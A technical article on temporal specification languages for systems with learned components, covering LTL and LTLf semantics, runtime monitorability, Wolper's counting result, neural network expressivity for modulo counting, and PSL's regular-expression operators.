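# Property specification languages for learned systems: what they can express beyond linear temporal logic, and how specifications are learned from behaviour

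## What does a temporal specification say, and what does a monitor check?

A property specification language is a formal notation for stating which events must happen in a system, which must never happen, and in what order. Because the notation has an exact meaning, a program can check a statement in it against a model of the system or a recording of a single run. The standard language of this kind is linear temporal logic (LTL). Lange recalls in *Linear Time Logics Around PSL* that Amir Pnueli took LTL from philosophy and introduced it to computer science in 1977.

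Such statements are harder to do without when a system has learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training, such as a classifier, a controller or a language-model agent. A colleague can read the conditions and branches in a hand-written controller. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a neural network, by contrast, as a program that emerges from data, without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation. According to *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025), the result is a lack of control over which algorithm the network learns and over how to debug it when it behaves badly. Nobody wrote the behaviour down, so anyone who wants to check it has to write the requirement separately.

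Take a delivery robot whose movements come from a trained policy, a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. Its owner has one requirement: after every pickup comes a delivery, with no other pickup in between. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this robot as their motivating example, and write the requirement in LTL as

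G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

### Reading the formula

"Pickup" and "deliver" are atomic propositions, basic yes-or-no statements about a single step. A labelling uses raw states or sensor data to determine which propositions are true at each step. The result is a trace, a sequence w = w₀w₁w₂… in which each wᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. For example, the trace {pickup}, ∅, {deliver} describes a robot that picks something up, travels for one step and delivers it.

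LTL adds two basic temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"), to the usual "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, define when a formula holds at position i of an infinite trace w, written w, i ⊨ φ:

- w, i ⊨ p if the proposition p is in wᵢ;
- w, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ does not hold at i, and w, i ⊨ φ ∨ ψ if at least one of the two holds at i;
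- w, i ⊨ X φ if w, i+1 ⊨ φ;
- w, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a position j ≥ i with w, j ⊨ ψ, and w, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

The table evaluates the delivery rule from the inside out on two traces. In both, nothing further happens after step 2.

| Step | Trace 1 | ¬pickup U deliver | pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver) | Trace 2 | ¬pickup U deliver | pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver) |
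|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {pickup} | false | true | {pickup} | false | **false** |
| 1 | ∅ | true | true | {pickup} | false | true |
| 2 | {deliver} | true | true | {deliver} | true | true |
| 3 onwards | ∅ | false | true | ∅ | false | true |

In trace 1 the only pickup is at step 0. For the implication to be true there, "no pickup until a delivery" must hold at step 1. It does, because step 1 contains no pickup and step 2 contains a delivery. At every other step the implication is true because its condition is false. The implication is therefore true at every step, so G holds and trace 1 satisfies the rule.

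In trace 2 the until-formula fails at step 1, which has a pickup and no delivery. That makes the implication false at step 0, and a single false entry makes G false. The violation comes from the first pickup, which has no delivery of its own, since the delivery that follows immediately after the second pickup belongs to the second.

Writing the rule in LTL also settles cases that the English leaves open. Suppose the robot picks up and delivers within a single step, {pickup, deliver}, and then does nothing. This run violates the rule, because X means that only deliveries after the pickup step count. The looser formula G(pickup → F deliver) accepts both this run and trace 2. Less obviously, a robot satisfies the rule if it delivers a parcel it never picked up, or if it stands still forever.

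### Traces that end, and traces that loop

Infinite traces suit a controller that has no planned end. Robot episodes, agent sessions and log files do end, so their properties can be written in LTLf, which is LTL on finite traces. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) attributes LTLf to De Giacomo and Vardi (2013). LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but the second argument of U must hold by the last step of the trace, and X φ requires that a next step exist.

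That second condition is a choice. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the end of a finite trace, from a weak next, which is true there. If a recording ends at the step where a pickup occurs, it violates the delivery rule under the strong next but satisfies it under the weak next. If the recording runs for one more idle step, both versions of the rule are false, because the until-formula is now evaluated at that step and no delivery occurs. Over infinite traces the two operators are equivalent, because a next step always exists.

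Some formulas mean something entirely different over finite traces than over infinite ones. Over infinite traces, G F recharge means that the robot recharges infinitely often. Over finite traces, it means only that the robot is recharging at the last step, because F recharge must hold at that step too and no later steps exist. A claim about what a formula expresses is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of trace.

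Many infinite traces consist of a finite start u followed by a finite loop v that repeats forever, written u·v^ω, so they can be stored without listing every step. Trace 1 has this form, with the idle step ∅ as its loop. If any trace satisfies an LTL formula φ, then some looping trace does, with a start of at most 2^|φ| steps and a loop of at most |φ|·2^|φ| steps, where |φ| is the size of the formula; *Interval vs. Point Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2017) cites this as a known property of LTL. For a formula of size 7, the limits are 128 and 896 steps. If two LTL formulas φ and ψ differ in meaning, some trace satisfies one but not the other, say φ but not ψ. Then φ ∧ ¬ψ is satisfiable, so some looping trace satisfies it. This matters when a program has to learn a formula from examples, because finitely described traces are enough to tell any two such candidates apart.

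### What a monitor can conclude from a prefix

A monitor is a program that reads a trace, during or after the run, and reports whether a specification holds. While the system is still running, the monitor has only a prefix of the trace, so its verdict has to account for every possible continuation. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the usual three verdicts: "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. A "true" or "false" is permanent because further steps only narrow the set of continuations.

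The classical setting treats the system as a black box and assumes that any continuation is possible. This is usually the appropriate assumption for a trained policy. A model of the system can allow earlier verdicts. In one of Bollig's examples, the system emits exactly one special signal, either an all-clear or an error. A monitor that uses this model can confirm as soon as it receives the all-clear that no error will ever occur. Without the model, it could not rule out a later error.

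Formula progression is one way to compute verdicts. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Roy and Huang use it to compare candidate formulas. If φ is the delivery rule, the remaining requirement after {pickup} is φ ∧ (¬pickup U deliver). Idle steps leave it unchanged, and a delivery without a new pickup brings it back to φ. A second pickup without a delivery turns it into "false". These three formulas are the states of a complete monitor: no delivery owed, a delivery owed, and rule broken. Small monitors like this one are common for simple rules, but *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives the size of the general construction as doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

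How much a monitor can ever report depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Prefix that settles it as false | Prefix that settles it as true |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬hole (never fall into a hole) | any prefix with a fall | none |
| F deliver (deliver at some point) | none | any prefix with a delivery |
| the delivery rule | any prefix with a second pickup before the delivery | none |
| G F recharge (recharge again and again) | none | none |

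G ¬hole (the robot never falls into a hole) is a safety property, which means every violation shows up in some finite prefix of the run. A monitor can detect a fall, but it can never confirm that the property holds, because the robot might still fall later. F deliver (the robot eventually delivers) is a co-safety property, so a monitor can confirm that it holds once the robot delivers, but can never report a violation, because the robot might still deliver later. A monitor can never reach either verdict on G F recharge (the robot recharges infinitely often), because any prefix, however long the robot has gone without recharging, extends both to a run with endless recharging and to a run with no further recharging.

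Bollig calls a formula monitorable if every prefix has some finite extension that yields a definite verdict. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, but G F recharge is not. The delivery rule is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, but it is monitorable because two pickups in a row violate it at any point. A robot that picks up one parcel and never delivers it also violates the rule, but no prefix of that run proves the violation, so the monitor would output "?" indefinitely. Detecting this kind of violation requires a deadline, which can be expressed in plain LTL only by counting steps.

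A "?" can therefore mean two things. The first is that the formula is undecided so far but the next step may settle it, which *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) illustrates with p U q after a run of p's. The second is that no extension of the prefix leads to a verdict, and the literature calls such a prefix "ugly". Some formulas, such as X recharge ∨ G F recharge, have prefixes of both sorts. If the robot recharges at its second step, the formula is permanently true, and if it does not, no later observation can decide it. Bollig's definition counts this formula as not monitorable because a single ugly prefix is enough to rule a formula out. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) points to several competing definitions and builds a logic for comparing them.

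### Where the propositions come from

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct, which is harmless in a simulated grid. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines the labelling as a function from a state, an action and the next state to a set of propositions. In the paper's office grid, this function looks up which special location the agent has reached.

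A robot with a camera has no such table. To decide whether "the gripper is holding the object" is true of an image, engineers need a classifier, a detector or a hand-made feature extractor. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, warn that these extra modules introduce brittleness, calibration errors and domain dependence, and that every new concept in the specification may require another module. Their approach compares an encoding of the current image with encodings of reference images, and counts the proposition as true when the distance is below a threshold. In their example, the proposition is "object not grasped" and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the proposition holds for three frames and fails on the fourth, when the gripper grasps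 the object. A threshold of 0.43 would have missed the grasp. The encoder is itself a trained model, so the labelling is still learned. In *Time to Reason* (2026), which goes further in this direction, a perception network gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1, a temporal-logic module evaluates the formula on those values, and the resulting error trains the network.

The channel that carries correct labels to the monitor can also introduce errors. Ferguson and colleagues model channels that lose a step, swap two neighbouring steps or corrupt one, and mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrived out of order. Any of these errors can change the monitor's verdict on the delivery rule. If the robot produces {pickup}, {deliver}, {pickup}, {deliver} and the channel loses the first delivery, the monitor reads two pickups in a row and reports a violation that did not happen.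 The monitor can also miss a real violation if the robot picks up twice in a row and the channel loses one of the pickups.

A permanent verdict is useful when the labels are right, but it makes the false alarm worse, because a monitor that reaches "false" through one bad label stays there. The mathematics guarantees that the verdict is correct for the trace, but whether the trace matches what the robot did depends on the labelling.

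### When one language is more expressive than another

A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement. The expressive power of a language is the set of properties its formulas can define, whatever their length. Language A is at least as expressive as language B if A can define every property that B can, over the same kind of trace. It is strictly more expressive if it can also define a property that B cannot. Proving that A is at least as expressive usually means giving a translation from B to A. To prove that it is strictly more expressive, one must also find a property definable in A and show that no formula of B defines it. LTL defines exactly the star-free languages over infinite traces, and the hardware standard PSL can define more properties because it adds regular expressions.

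To compare the succinctness of two languages, Lange requires every formula of one to have an equivalent in the other whose size is within a given function of the original's size. The choice of size measure matters. Neider and Roy count distinct subformulas, while Roy and Huang count the nodes of the syntax tree, which can be exponentially more numerous. The delivery rule has size 7 by both measures.

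Two languages can express the same properties but need formulas of very different lengths. LTLf defines the same properties as its pure-past version, whose operators look backwards from the last step of a finite trace. In the pure-past version, "end on a delivery, having never fallen into a hole" is deliver ∧ H ¬hole, where H means "at every step so far". In LTLf, it is G F deliver ∧ G ¬hole. *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) proves that each language can be exponentially more succinct than the other. Each has some family of properties for which its formulas grow linearly while all equivalents in the other language grow exponentially.

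The choice also affects the size of the monitor. A pure-past formula compiles into a deterministic automaton, which a monitor can run directly, and the automaton's size is at most singly exponential in the length of the formula. No compilation guarantees that bound for LTLf.

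## Which behaviours can linear temporal logic not describe?

Suppose the delivery robot has to check its battery at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, while checks at odd steps are optional. Let p stand for "the robot checks its battery". A trace w satisfies the requirement, even(p), if p is in w₀, w₂, w₄ and every later even position. A monitor needs only one bit of memory to check this rule, but Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula defines it. His practical example was a program that has to test a condition every n steps.

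### Two formulas that come close

The first candidate formula for even(p) is p ∧ G(p ↔ X ¬p). It requires p to be true at step 0 and to change value at every step after that, so it defines strict alternation, which is too strong. A robot that checks its battery at every step satisfies even(p) but violates the formula, a counterexample Wolper himself gives.

The second candidate, p ∧ G(p → X X p), forces a check at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. But if there is also an optional check at step 1, the formula forces a check at every later odd step. It therefore wrongly rejects the trace {p}, {p}, {p}, ∅, followed by {p} forever, which satisfies even(p) because its only gap is at step 3.

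Under strict alternation, the value of p at a step shows whether the step is even. Under even(p), an odd step with an optional check looks the same as an even step, so the only way to tell them apart is to count from the start of the trace.

### Wolper's theorem

Let T(i) be the infinite trace in which p holds at every step except step i, and in which nothing else ever holds. Wolper's theorem concerns formulas with a given number of next-operators:

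*If an LTL formula contains n next-operators, it has the same truth value on every trace T(i) with i > n.*

The formula X X p, with n = 2, is false on T(2) and true on T(3), T(4) and all later ones. In general, p preceded by n next-operators distinguishes T(n) from T(n+1), but no formula with n next-operators distinguishes T(n+1) from T(n+2), so the bound is exact.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, and uses the fact that deleting the first step of T(i) gives T(i−1). Let val(f, i) be the truth value of f on T(i). The induction hypothesis is that the theorem holds for the parts of the formula.

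- **p.** Here n = 0. Every T(i) with i > 0 starts with a step where p holds, so the value is always "true".
- **¬f and f ∨ g.** The parts contain at most n next-operators each, so their values are constant for i > n, and so is any combination of them.
- **X f.** By the observation, val(X f, i) = val(f, i−1). The part f contains n−1 next-operators, and i > n means i−1 > n−1, so the value is constant.
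- **f U g.** An until-formula holds now if g holds now, or if f holds now and the until-formula holds at the next step. Hence val(f U g, i) = val(g, i) ∨ (val(f, i) ∧ val(f U g, i−1)). For i > n, f and g have constant values, say a and b. Let c be the value of f U g on T(n). Then its value on T(n+1) is b ∨ (a ∧ c). On T(n+2) it is b ∨ (a ∧ (b ∨ (a ∧ c))), which simplifies to b ∨ (a ∧ c) again, and the same simplification works at every later i.

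F and G need no separate cases because they abbreviate until-formulas. Wolper's U is a weaker variant that does not require g ever to happen, but it unfolds in the same way. In the last case, an until-formula can depend on steps arbitrarily far ahead, but adding one more step to the front of a long row of identical steps does not change its value.

Suppose a formula φ with five next-operators defines even(p). T(6) has its gap at an even step and violates even(p), while T(7) has its gap at an odd step and satisfies it. Since 6 and 7 are both greater than 5, φ has the same value on both traces, which is a contradiction. A formula with 100 next-operators fails in the same way on T(101) and T(102). Every formula has finitely many next-operators, so no formula defines even(p). Wolper reaches the same conclusion for every period m ≥ 2. For "every third step" and five next-operators, T(6) and T(7)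 again give the contradiction, because 6 is a multiple of 3 and 7 is not.

The induction still works if n is the nesting depth of next-operators rather than their number. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on the size of formulas, even when size counts only distinct subformulas. *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* (Roy, Fisman and Neider, 2020) uses this to show that any LTL formula separating T(2n) from T(2n+1) has size at least 2n, while a PSL formula of constant size is enough. For n = 50, a learner confined to LTL needs a formula of size at least 100 to separate T(100) from T(101).

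Some LTL formula can always fit a finite set of examples, but it may be very long. The same is true of runs with a known maximum length. For runs of exactly 1,000 steps, the formula p ∧ X X (p ∧ X X (p ∧ …)), with 500 copies of p and 998 next-operators, requires p at every even step from 0 to 998. This formula is hard to read, and it requires nothing of step 1,000 if a later version of the robot runs longer.

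### What LTL defines: first-order logic and star-free languages

Wolper's theorem rules out one family of properties. Two other results describe everything that LTL can define.

One of them compares LTL with first-order logic over the order of steps. In that logic variables stand for steps, p(x) means that p holds at step x, x < y means that x comes before y, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" range over steps. Translating LTL into it is straightforward. Kumar, in *The Expressive Power of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, translates f U g at step x as

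∃y (x ≤ y ∧ g(y) ∧ ∀z (x ≤ z < y → f(z))),

and shows that three variables, reused as necessary, suffice for any LTL formula. The opposite direction is much harder. Hans Kamp proved in his doctoral thesis of 1968 that temporal logic with "until" and its past counterpart "since" can define whatever first-order logic can. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed in 1980 that the future operators are enough.

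Kamp called such logics "expressively complete". Wolper thought the name was a poor choice for computer science because first-order logic over the order of steps cannot define even(p) either. First-order logic can identify step 5 as the step with exactly five steps before it. But the even steps form an infinite set, and first-order quantifiers range over single steps, not sets of steps.

Although the two logics are equally expressive, satisfiability is much harder to decide for first-order logic than for LTL. For LTL the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula. For first-order logic it is nonelementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

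The other result describes the same properties without any logic. A language of finite strings is star-free if it can be built from single symbols and the empty string with union, concatenation and complement, but without the star, which stands for unbounded repetition. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives two examples. The language (ab)*, which contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on, corresponds to strict alternation. Although it is written with a star, it is star-free because it is the complement of a simpler set, the strings that begin with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The language (aa)*, which contains the strings with an even number of a's and no other symbols, corresponds to counting steps modulo two and has no star-free description. Wolfgang Thomas extended the match between first-order logic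 and star-free languages to infinite traces.

### The counter-free test

An algorithm can determine whether LTL can express a given automaton's language. The table shows one automaton for even(p) and one for strict alternation. Both read one step at a time, and once either reaches "reject", it stays there.

| Automaton | State | Next step has p | Next step lacks p |
|---|---|---|---|
| even(p) | even: p required (start) | go to odd | reject |
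| even(p) | odd: p optional | go to even | go to even |
| alternation | p expected (start) | go to "p forbidden" | reject |
| alternation | p forbidden | reject | go to "p expected" |

An automaton contains a counter if reading some finite word repeatedly takes it around a cycle of two or more different states. In the automaton for even(p), the one-step word {p} leads from even to odd and from odd back to even, so the automaton counts modulo two. The automaton for alternation also moves back and forth between two states, but it contains no counter. Reading {p} once takes it from the first state to the second, and reading {p} again makes it reject. Reading the two-step word {p}, ∅ returns it to the first state, so repeating that word gives only a cycle of length one.

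Marcel-Paul Schützenberger's theorem of 1965 states that a regular language is star-free exactly when its minimal deterministic automaton contains no counter, so checking for counters is a complete test for finite traces. Here, each language is the set of finite traces that have not yet violated a given property. The automaton has to be minimal because, for example, one that alternates between two accepting states at every step contains a counter even though it accepts every trace. Merging the two states removes the counter.

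*On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) gives a short proof of the algebraic version. A language has an LTL formula over finite traces exactly when its syntactic semigroup is finite and aperiodic. This semigroup consists of the effects that words have on the states of the minimal automaton. It is aperiodic if, for every word and every large enough k, reading the word k times has the same effect as reading it k+1 times. For even(p), an odd number of readings of {p} exchanges the two states and an even number restores them, so the semigroup is not aperiodic. A program can compute the semigroup and so decide whether a requirement given as an automaton has an LTL formula.

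The test also detects modulo counting in rules that count events, whereas even(p) counts steps. One such rule is "by the end of the episode, the robot has pressed the lamp switch an even number of times". Each press changes the parity and steps without a press leave it unchanged, so the word {press} is again a counter of length two. This language is known as PARITY.

### Adding a proposition to the trace

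An engineer may object that the limit is trivial to get around. Let the trace record one more proposition, q, which is true exactly at the even steps. The requirement then becomes an LTL formula:

q ∧ G(q ↔ X ¬q) ∧ G(q → p).

The first two parts describe q, and the third requires a check whenever q is true. The formula rejects T(6), where q is true and p is false at step 6, and accepts T(7), where q is false at the gap. This does not contradict Wolper's theorem, because the induction depended on getting T(6) by deleting the first step of T(7). With q included, that deletion shifts the values of q by one step, so it no longer gives T(6).

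The objection is sound as practical advice, and many systems record a step number anyway. But the rule still needs memory, which has moved from the formula to the labelling. Some other component now has to compute the bit that the automaton kept in its state and add it to the trace. If the labelling depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, it can produce q only if the system's state already contains a clock bit. Otherwise the labelling needs its own memory, which makes it a small automaton that counts modulo two, and someone has to design and check it.

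This approach is riskier for event counting, particularly if the labelling is learned. To express PARITY this way, q has to flip exactly when the robot presses the switch, so one missed press inverts q for the rest of the run. Suppose a camera-based detector misses each press independently with 1% probability. After 100 presses, q is wrong if the number of misses is odd, which has probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 43%.

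It also matters which component sets q. If the robot stamps q on every step and the channel to the monitor loses one step, the remaining stamps are still correct, and the loss can be detected with the second part of the formula because two neighbouring steps carry the same value of q. If the monitor adds q on arrival, every label after the lost step is wrong. The two-state automaton has the same weakness if it runs on the monitor's side.

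The formula above defines a star-free set of traces over p and q. Erasing q from these traces leaves exactly the traces that satisfy even(p), and that set is not star-free. LTL is therefore not closed under hiding a proposition. Quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL) adds hiding as an operator. The formula ∃q φ holds on a trace if some way of adding q to the trace makes φ true. Wolper writes even(p) in this logic essentially as the formula above with ∃q in front. The specification then provides the memory, so the trace needs no extra proposition.

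The general quantifier makes satisfiability nonelementary in the resulting logic, QPTL. Counting alone does not cause this complexity, since Wolper's extension of LTL can express even(p) and its satisfiability problem is still PSPACE-complete, as for LTL. Wolper's logic has an operator for every right-linear grammar, a set of rules that generates a string from left to right, one symbol at a time. For even(p), the grammar alternates between two rules, one producing a step where p holds and the other an arbitrary step. Neither language replaced LTL, which Lange attributes to QPTL's complexity and the inconvenient syntax of Wolper's logic. In PSL, a later language, even(p) can be written with a short regular expression.

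### Which neural networks can count modulo a number?

Whether this matters for learned components depends partly on what they can compute. Theorists usually study a network as a recogniser, which reads a finite string and accepts or rejects it. If an architecture recognises only star-free languages, LTL can describe every language that such a network recognises. If it can count modulo a number, training may produce a component whose behaviour no LTL formula describes exactly. An architecture that cannot count in this way will fail on long inputs when the task requires it, and a monitor restricted to LTL has no formula for the requirement that the component violates.

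Yang and colleagues prove that masked hard-attention transformers, a variant of the architecture behind most language models, recognise exactly the star-free languages. The theorem assumes that each attention head takes its information from a single position, that a position never attends to itself, and that the network receives no position embeddings, which are extra inputs encoding where each symbol stands. If positions may attend to themselves, as in standard transformers, the class shrinks and no longer includes even (ab)*. With position embeddings made of sine waves of rational frequency, the class grows to include (aa)* but still not PARITY. Like q, such an embedding supplies the position within a cycle from outside, which helps with counting steps but not events.

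Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) analyses that case, assuming fixed numerical precision, attention to earlier positions only, and no position encodings. Such transformers are exactly as expressive as LTL with a single temporal operator, "at some earlier position", which can describe only some of the star-free languages. The paper's experiments are consistent with this result. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the best of 15 transformer runs classified 52.1% of longer PARITY strings correctly, which is close to guessing, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, reached 100%.

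Some models also contain heads that attend only to nearby positions. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that adding heads restricted to the immediately preceding position adds a "previous step" operator. The resulting models still cannot express some star-free languages, such as correctly nested brackets of depth at most two. Common position encodings also do not give these models exact modulo information, which would require the rational variant.

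These theorems apply to a network that reads its input once and answers. A language-model agent also reads back the text it writes, so it can store a count there. For example, an agent that writes "even" or "odd" after each event adds q to its own trace. Yang and colleagues cite a result by Pérez and others that transformers allowed a polynomial number of output steps recognise every language decidable in polynomial time, although under a different idealisation of attention.

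Recurrent networks carry a state from step to step, and traditional ones can emulate any finite automaton at finite precision. State-space models are a faster kind of recurrent network that, at each step, multiplies every entry of the state by a factor, called a gate, and adds a term that depends on the input. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that when the number of fractional bits is limited, models whose gates depend on the input and are never negative, such as Mamba, can model every star-free language but no other regular language. On a long string of 1s, the activations of such a model converge, so the state loses the parity of the string's length. A gate of −1 would preserve the parity by flipping the sign of the state at each 1.

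Later papers show what other gates can do. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) shows that one layer with fixed complex gates can count steps modulo m, because each step rotates the state by a fraction of a full turn. PARITY needs a layer whose gates both depend on the input and can be negative. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at finite precision, one layer with input-dependent complex gates can track a group of operations if and only if their order makes no difference. This includes counting modulo any number. With more layers, a model can also track some groups where order matters, such as the permutations of three objects. In the paper's experiments, however, multi-layer models often failed to learn these groups, even where the theorem guarantees that a solution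 exists.

Even the negative result for Mamba-like models depends on how the hardware represents numbers. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that models with nonnegative gates cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, but with unsigned integers they can do so for every even modulus. When integers wrap around on overflow, a nonnegative factor can act like a negative one. In eight-bit arithmetic, for example, 255 × 255 = 1, so 255 acts as −1. Compressing a trained model to integers changes the arithmetic in this way, so an analysis of the floating-point version may not apply to the version that runs on the robot.

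## What do regular expressions add, and at what cost?

The Property Specification Language (PSL) keeps the operators of LTL and adds regular expressions, the notation that programmers use to describe patterns in text. PSL can therefore count steps or events modulo any number. The worst-case complexity of checking a formula stays in the same class as for LTL if the patterns use only sequence, choice and repetition, but it increases exponentially if they also use intersection.

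### From chip design to an IEEE standard

PSL comes from hardware verification. In the 1990s chip makers began to use model checkers, programs that check a design against a temporal specification, and their engineers wanted a more convenient language than existing temporal logics. Eisner and Fisman, in *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, date the effort to standardise such a language to 1998. The industry body Accellera considered four languages, including Intel's ForSpec and IBM's Sugar. It built PSL on Sugar and adopted the main features of ForSpec. Tuerk and Schneider, in *From PSL to LTL*, date version 1.0 to April 2003 and version 1.1 to June 2004.

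PSL became IEEE standard 1850 in 2005, and IEEE revised the standard in 2010. IEEE has listed the revision as inactive since March 2021 (IEEE, 2010), a status for standards that go ten years without a new revision. SystemVerilog Assertions, part of IEEE 1800, extends LTL in the same way as PSL.

The full standard also covers hardware clocks, resets and variables. Its core is LTL, regular expressions and one operator that connects the two. This core isn't specific to chips, because a recording from a circuit and a trace from a robot are both sequences of steps at which propositions are true or false.

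### Patterns and triggers

The atoms of a PSL expression are Boolean combinations of propositions rather than letters, so several different atoms can match the same step. Let w[i, j) be the segment of the trace w from step i up to, but not including, step j. Roy and colleagues define when an expression matches a segment:

- a Boolean combination b matches w[i, j) if j = i+1 and b is true at step i;
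- ε matches only the empty segment;
- r + s matches if r or s does;
- r ∘ s matches if the segment splits into a part that matches r, followed by a part that matches s;
- r* matches if the segment is empty or splits into finitely many parts that each match r.

The triggers operator, also known as suffix implication, combines an expression r with a formula f:

w ⊨ r ↦ f if, for every i ≥ 1 such that w[0, i) matches r, the suffix of w that starts at step i−1 satisfies f.

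Whenever a prefix matches the pattern, f must hold from the last matched step. The pattern and the formula therefore overlap by one step.

In the formula (true ∘ true)* ↦ p, "true" matches any step, so the regular expression (true ∘ true)* matches every prefix of even length. The table shows the formula evaluated on a trace that begins ∅, {p}, ∅, {p}, {p}, ∅.

| Prefix length | Does the pattern match? | Last matched step | Does p hold there? |
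|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | – |
| 2 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 3 | no | – | – |
| 4 | yes | 3 | yes |
| 5 | no | – | – |
| 6 | yes | 5 | **no** |

The trace violates the formula at step 5. The missing p at steps 0 and 2 is not a violation, because the formula checks only steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. Eisner and Fisman describe the same formula as "p holds on every even position", which is correct only if counting starts at one. The property even(p), which requires p at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, needs a pattern that is one step longer, as in (true ∘ true)* ∘ true ↦ p.

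### A self-check at every fourth step

Suppose a trained network controls the robot's arm, and its engineers require a self-check at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on. PSL abbreviates k repetitions of r as r[\*k], so the rule is

(true[\*4])* ∘ true ↦ check.

A more realistic rule starts counting when the network takes control and stops when it hands control back. Let "start" be true only at the step of the takeover, and "on" at every step where the network is in control, including that one:

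G(start → ((on[\*4])* ∘ on ↦ check)).

Once "on" becomes false, longer prefixes cannot match, so the obligation ends. Writing "on" in place of "start" would be a mistake because each step with "on" would begin its own count. Every count requires a self-check at its first step, so the formula would require a self-check at every step under the network's control.

Counting events takes a slightly different pattern. The expression (¬deliver)* ∘ deliver matches everything up to and including the next delivery. PSL abbreviates k repetitions of this expression as deliver[→k]. The formula (deliver[→4])* ↦ X check requires a self-check immediately after every fourth delivery, however long the deliveries take.

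### Patterns that have to finish

An expression can also serve as a formula by itself. The strong form r! requires some prefix to match r. The weak form also accepts a trace that stays in a repeated part of the pattern forever. The delivery rule from the beginning becomes

(true* ∘ pickup) ↦ X ((¬pickup)* ∘ deliver)!

and without the exclamation mark it would permit a robot that picks up a parcel and then drives around indefinitely.

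The standard went through several definitions of the weak form. In version 1.0, a trace satisfied a weak expression if a prefix matched or every prefix had an extension that matched. Claessen and Mårtensson, in *An Operational Semantics for Weak PSL*, point out that a trace on which a never holds then satisfies true* ∘ a, but no trace satisfies true* ∘ false, although in both cases the match is incomplete only because its last step never occurs. Version 1.1 removed this difference by adding an artificial letter that satisfies even "false". The new definition still treated "false" differently from a ∩ (a ∘ a), which can never match because it requires one segment to be both one step and two steps long. Eisner and Fisman report that the 2010 revision adopted a definition without this problem. Engineers are unlikely to write such expressions deliberately, but a program that generates or simplifies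 specifications may produce them, and tools built for different versions can then give different results.

### Why PSL reaches every omega-regular language

A set of infinite traces is omega-regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. Eisner and Fisman cite the theorem that LTL with the triggers operator can define all such sets. One way to see this starts from the fact that every omega-regular set has a deterministic automaton that accepts or rejects a run based only on which states the run visits infinitely often.

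Let r(s, t) be a regular expression for the nonempty words that take the automaton from state s to state t, and let s₀ be the start state. The following formula holds exactly when the run visits t infinitely often:

¬(r(s₀, t) ↦ false) ∧ (r(s₀, t) ↦ X ¬(r(t, t) ↦ false)).

The formula r ↦ false means that no nonempty prefix matches r. The left half therefore requires the run to reach t at least once, and the right half requires every visit to be followed by another. A PSL formula can then use "and", "or" and "not" to list the combinations of states that the automaton accepts.

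PSL cannot go beyond this class. Lange translates the whole language, along with several related operators, into a logic that defines only omega-regular languages.

### Which operators are enough

Lange also asked which operators are responsible for the extra power. One candidate is Fʳ f, which holds if some prefix matches r and f holds from the last step of that prefix. It is the dual of triggers, since r ↦ f is equivalent to ¬Fʳ ¬f. Earlier work had shown that Fʳ and the Boolean operators are enough to define every omega-regular language. The same is therefore true of triggers, and of a version of until that takes a regular expression.

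Lange proves that a non-overlapping operator, which requires a segment that matches r and then f from the next step, is also sufficient. The translation splits the last step off each expression. It replaces r with a choice between pairs, each consisting of a shorter expression and a condition b on the final step, where f must hold together with b. For a formula of size n with k intersections, the translated formula has size at most of order nᵏ⁺¹.

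The closure operator is weaker. Cl(r) holds on a trace if every finite prefix can be extended to a word that matches r. By itself, it is incomparable with LTL:

- Cl((p ∘ true)*) defines even(p), which LTL cannot define.
- G F p, "p holds infinitely often", is an LTL formula, but no Boolean combination of closure formulas defines it.

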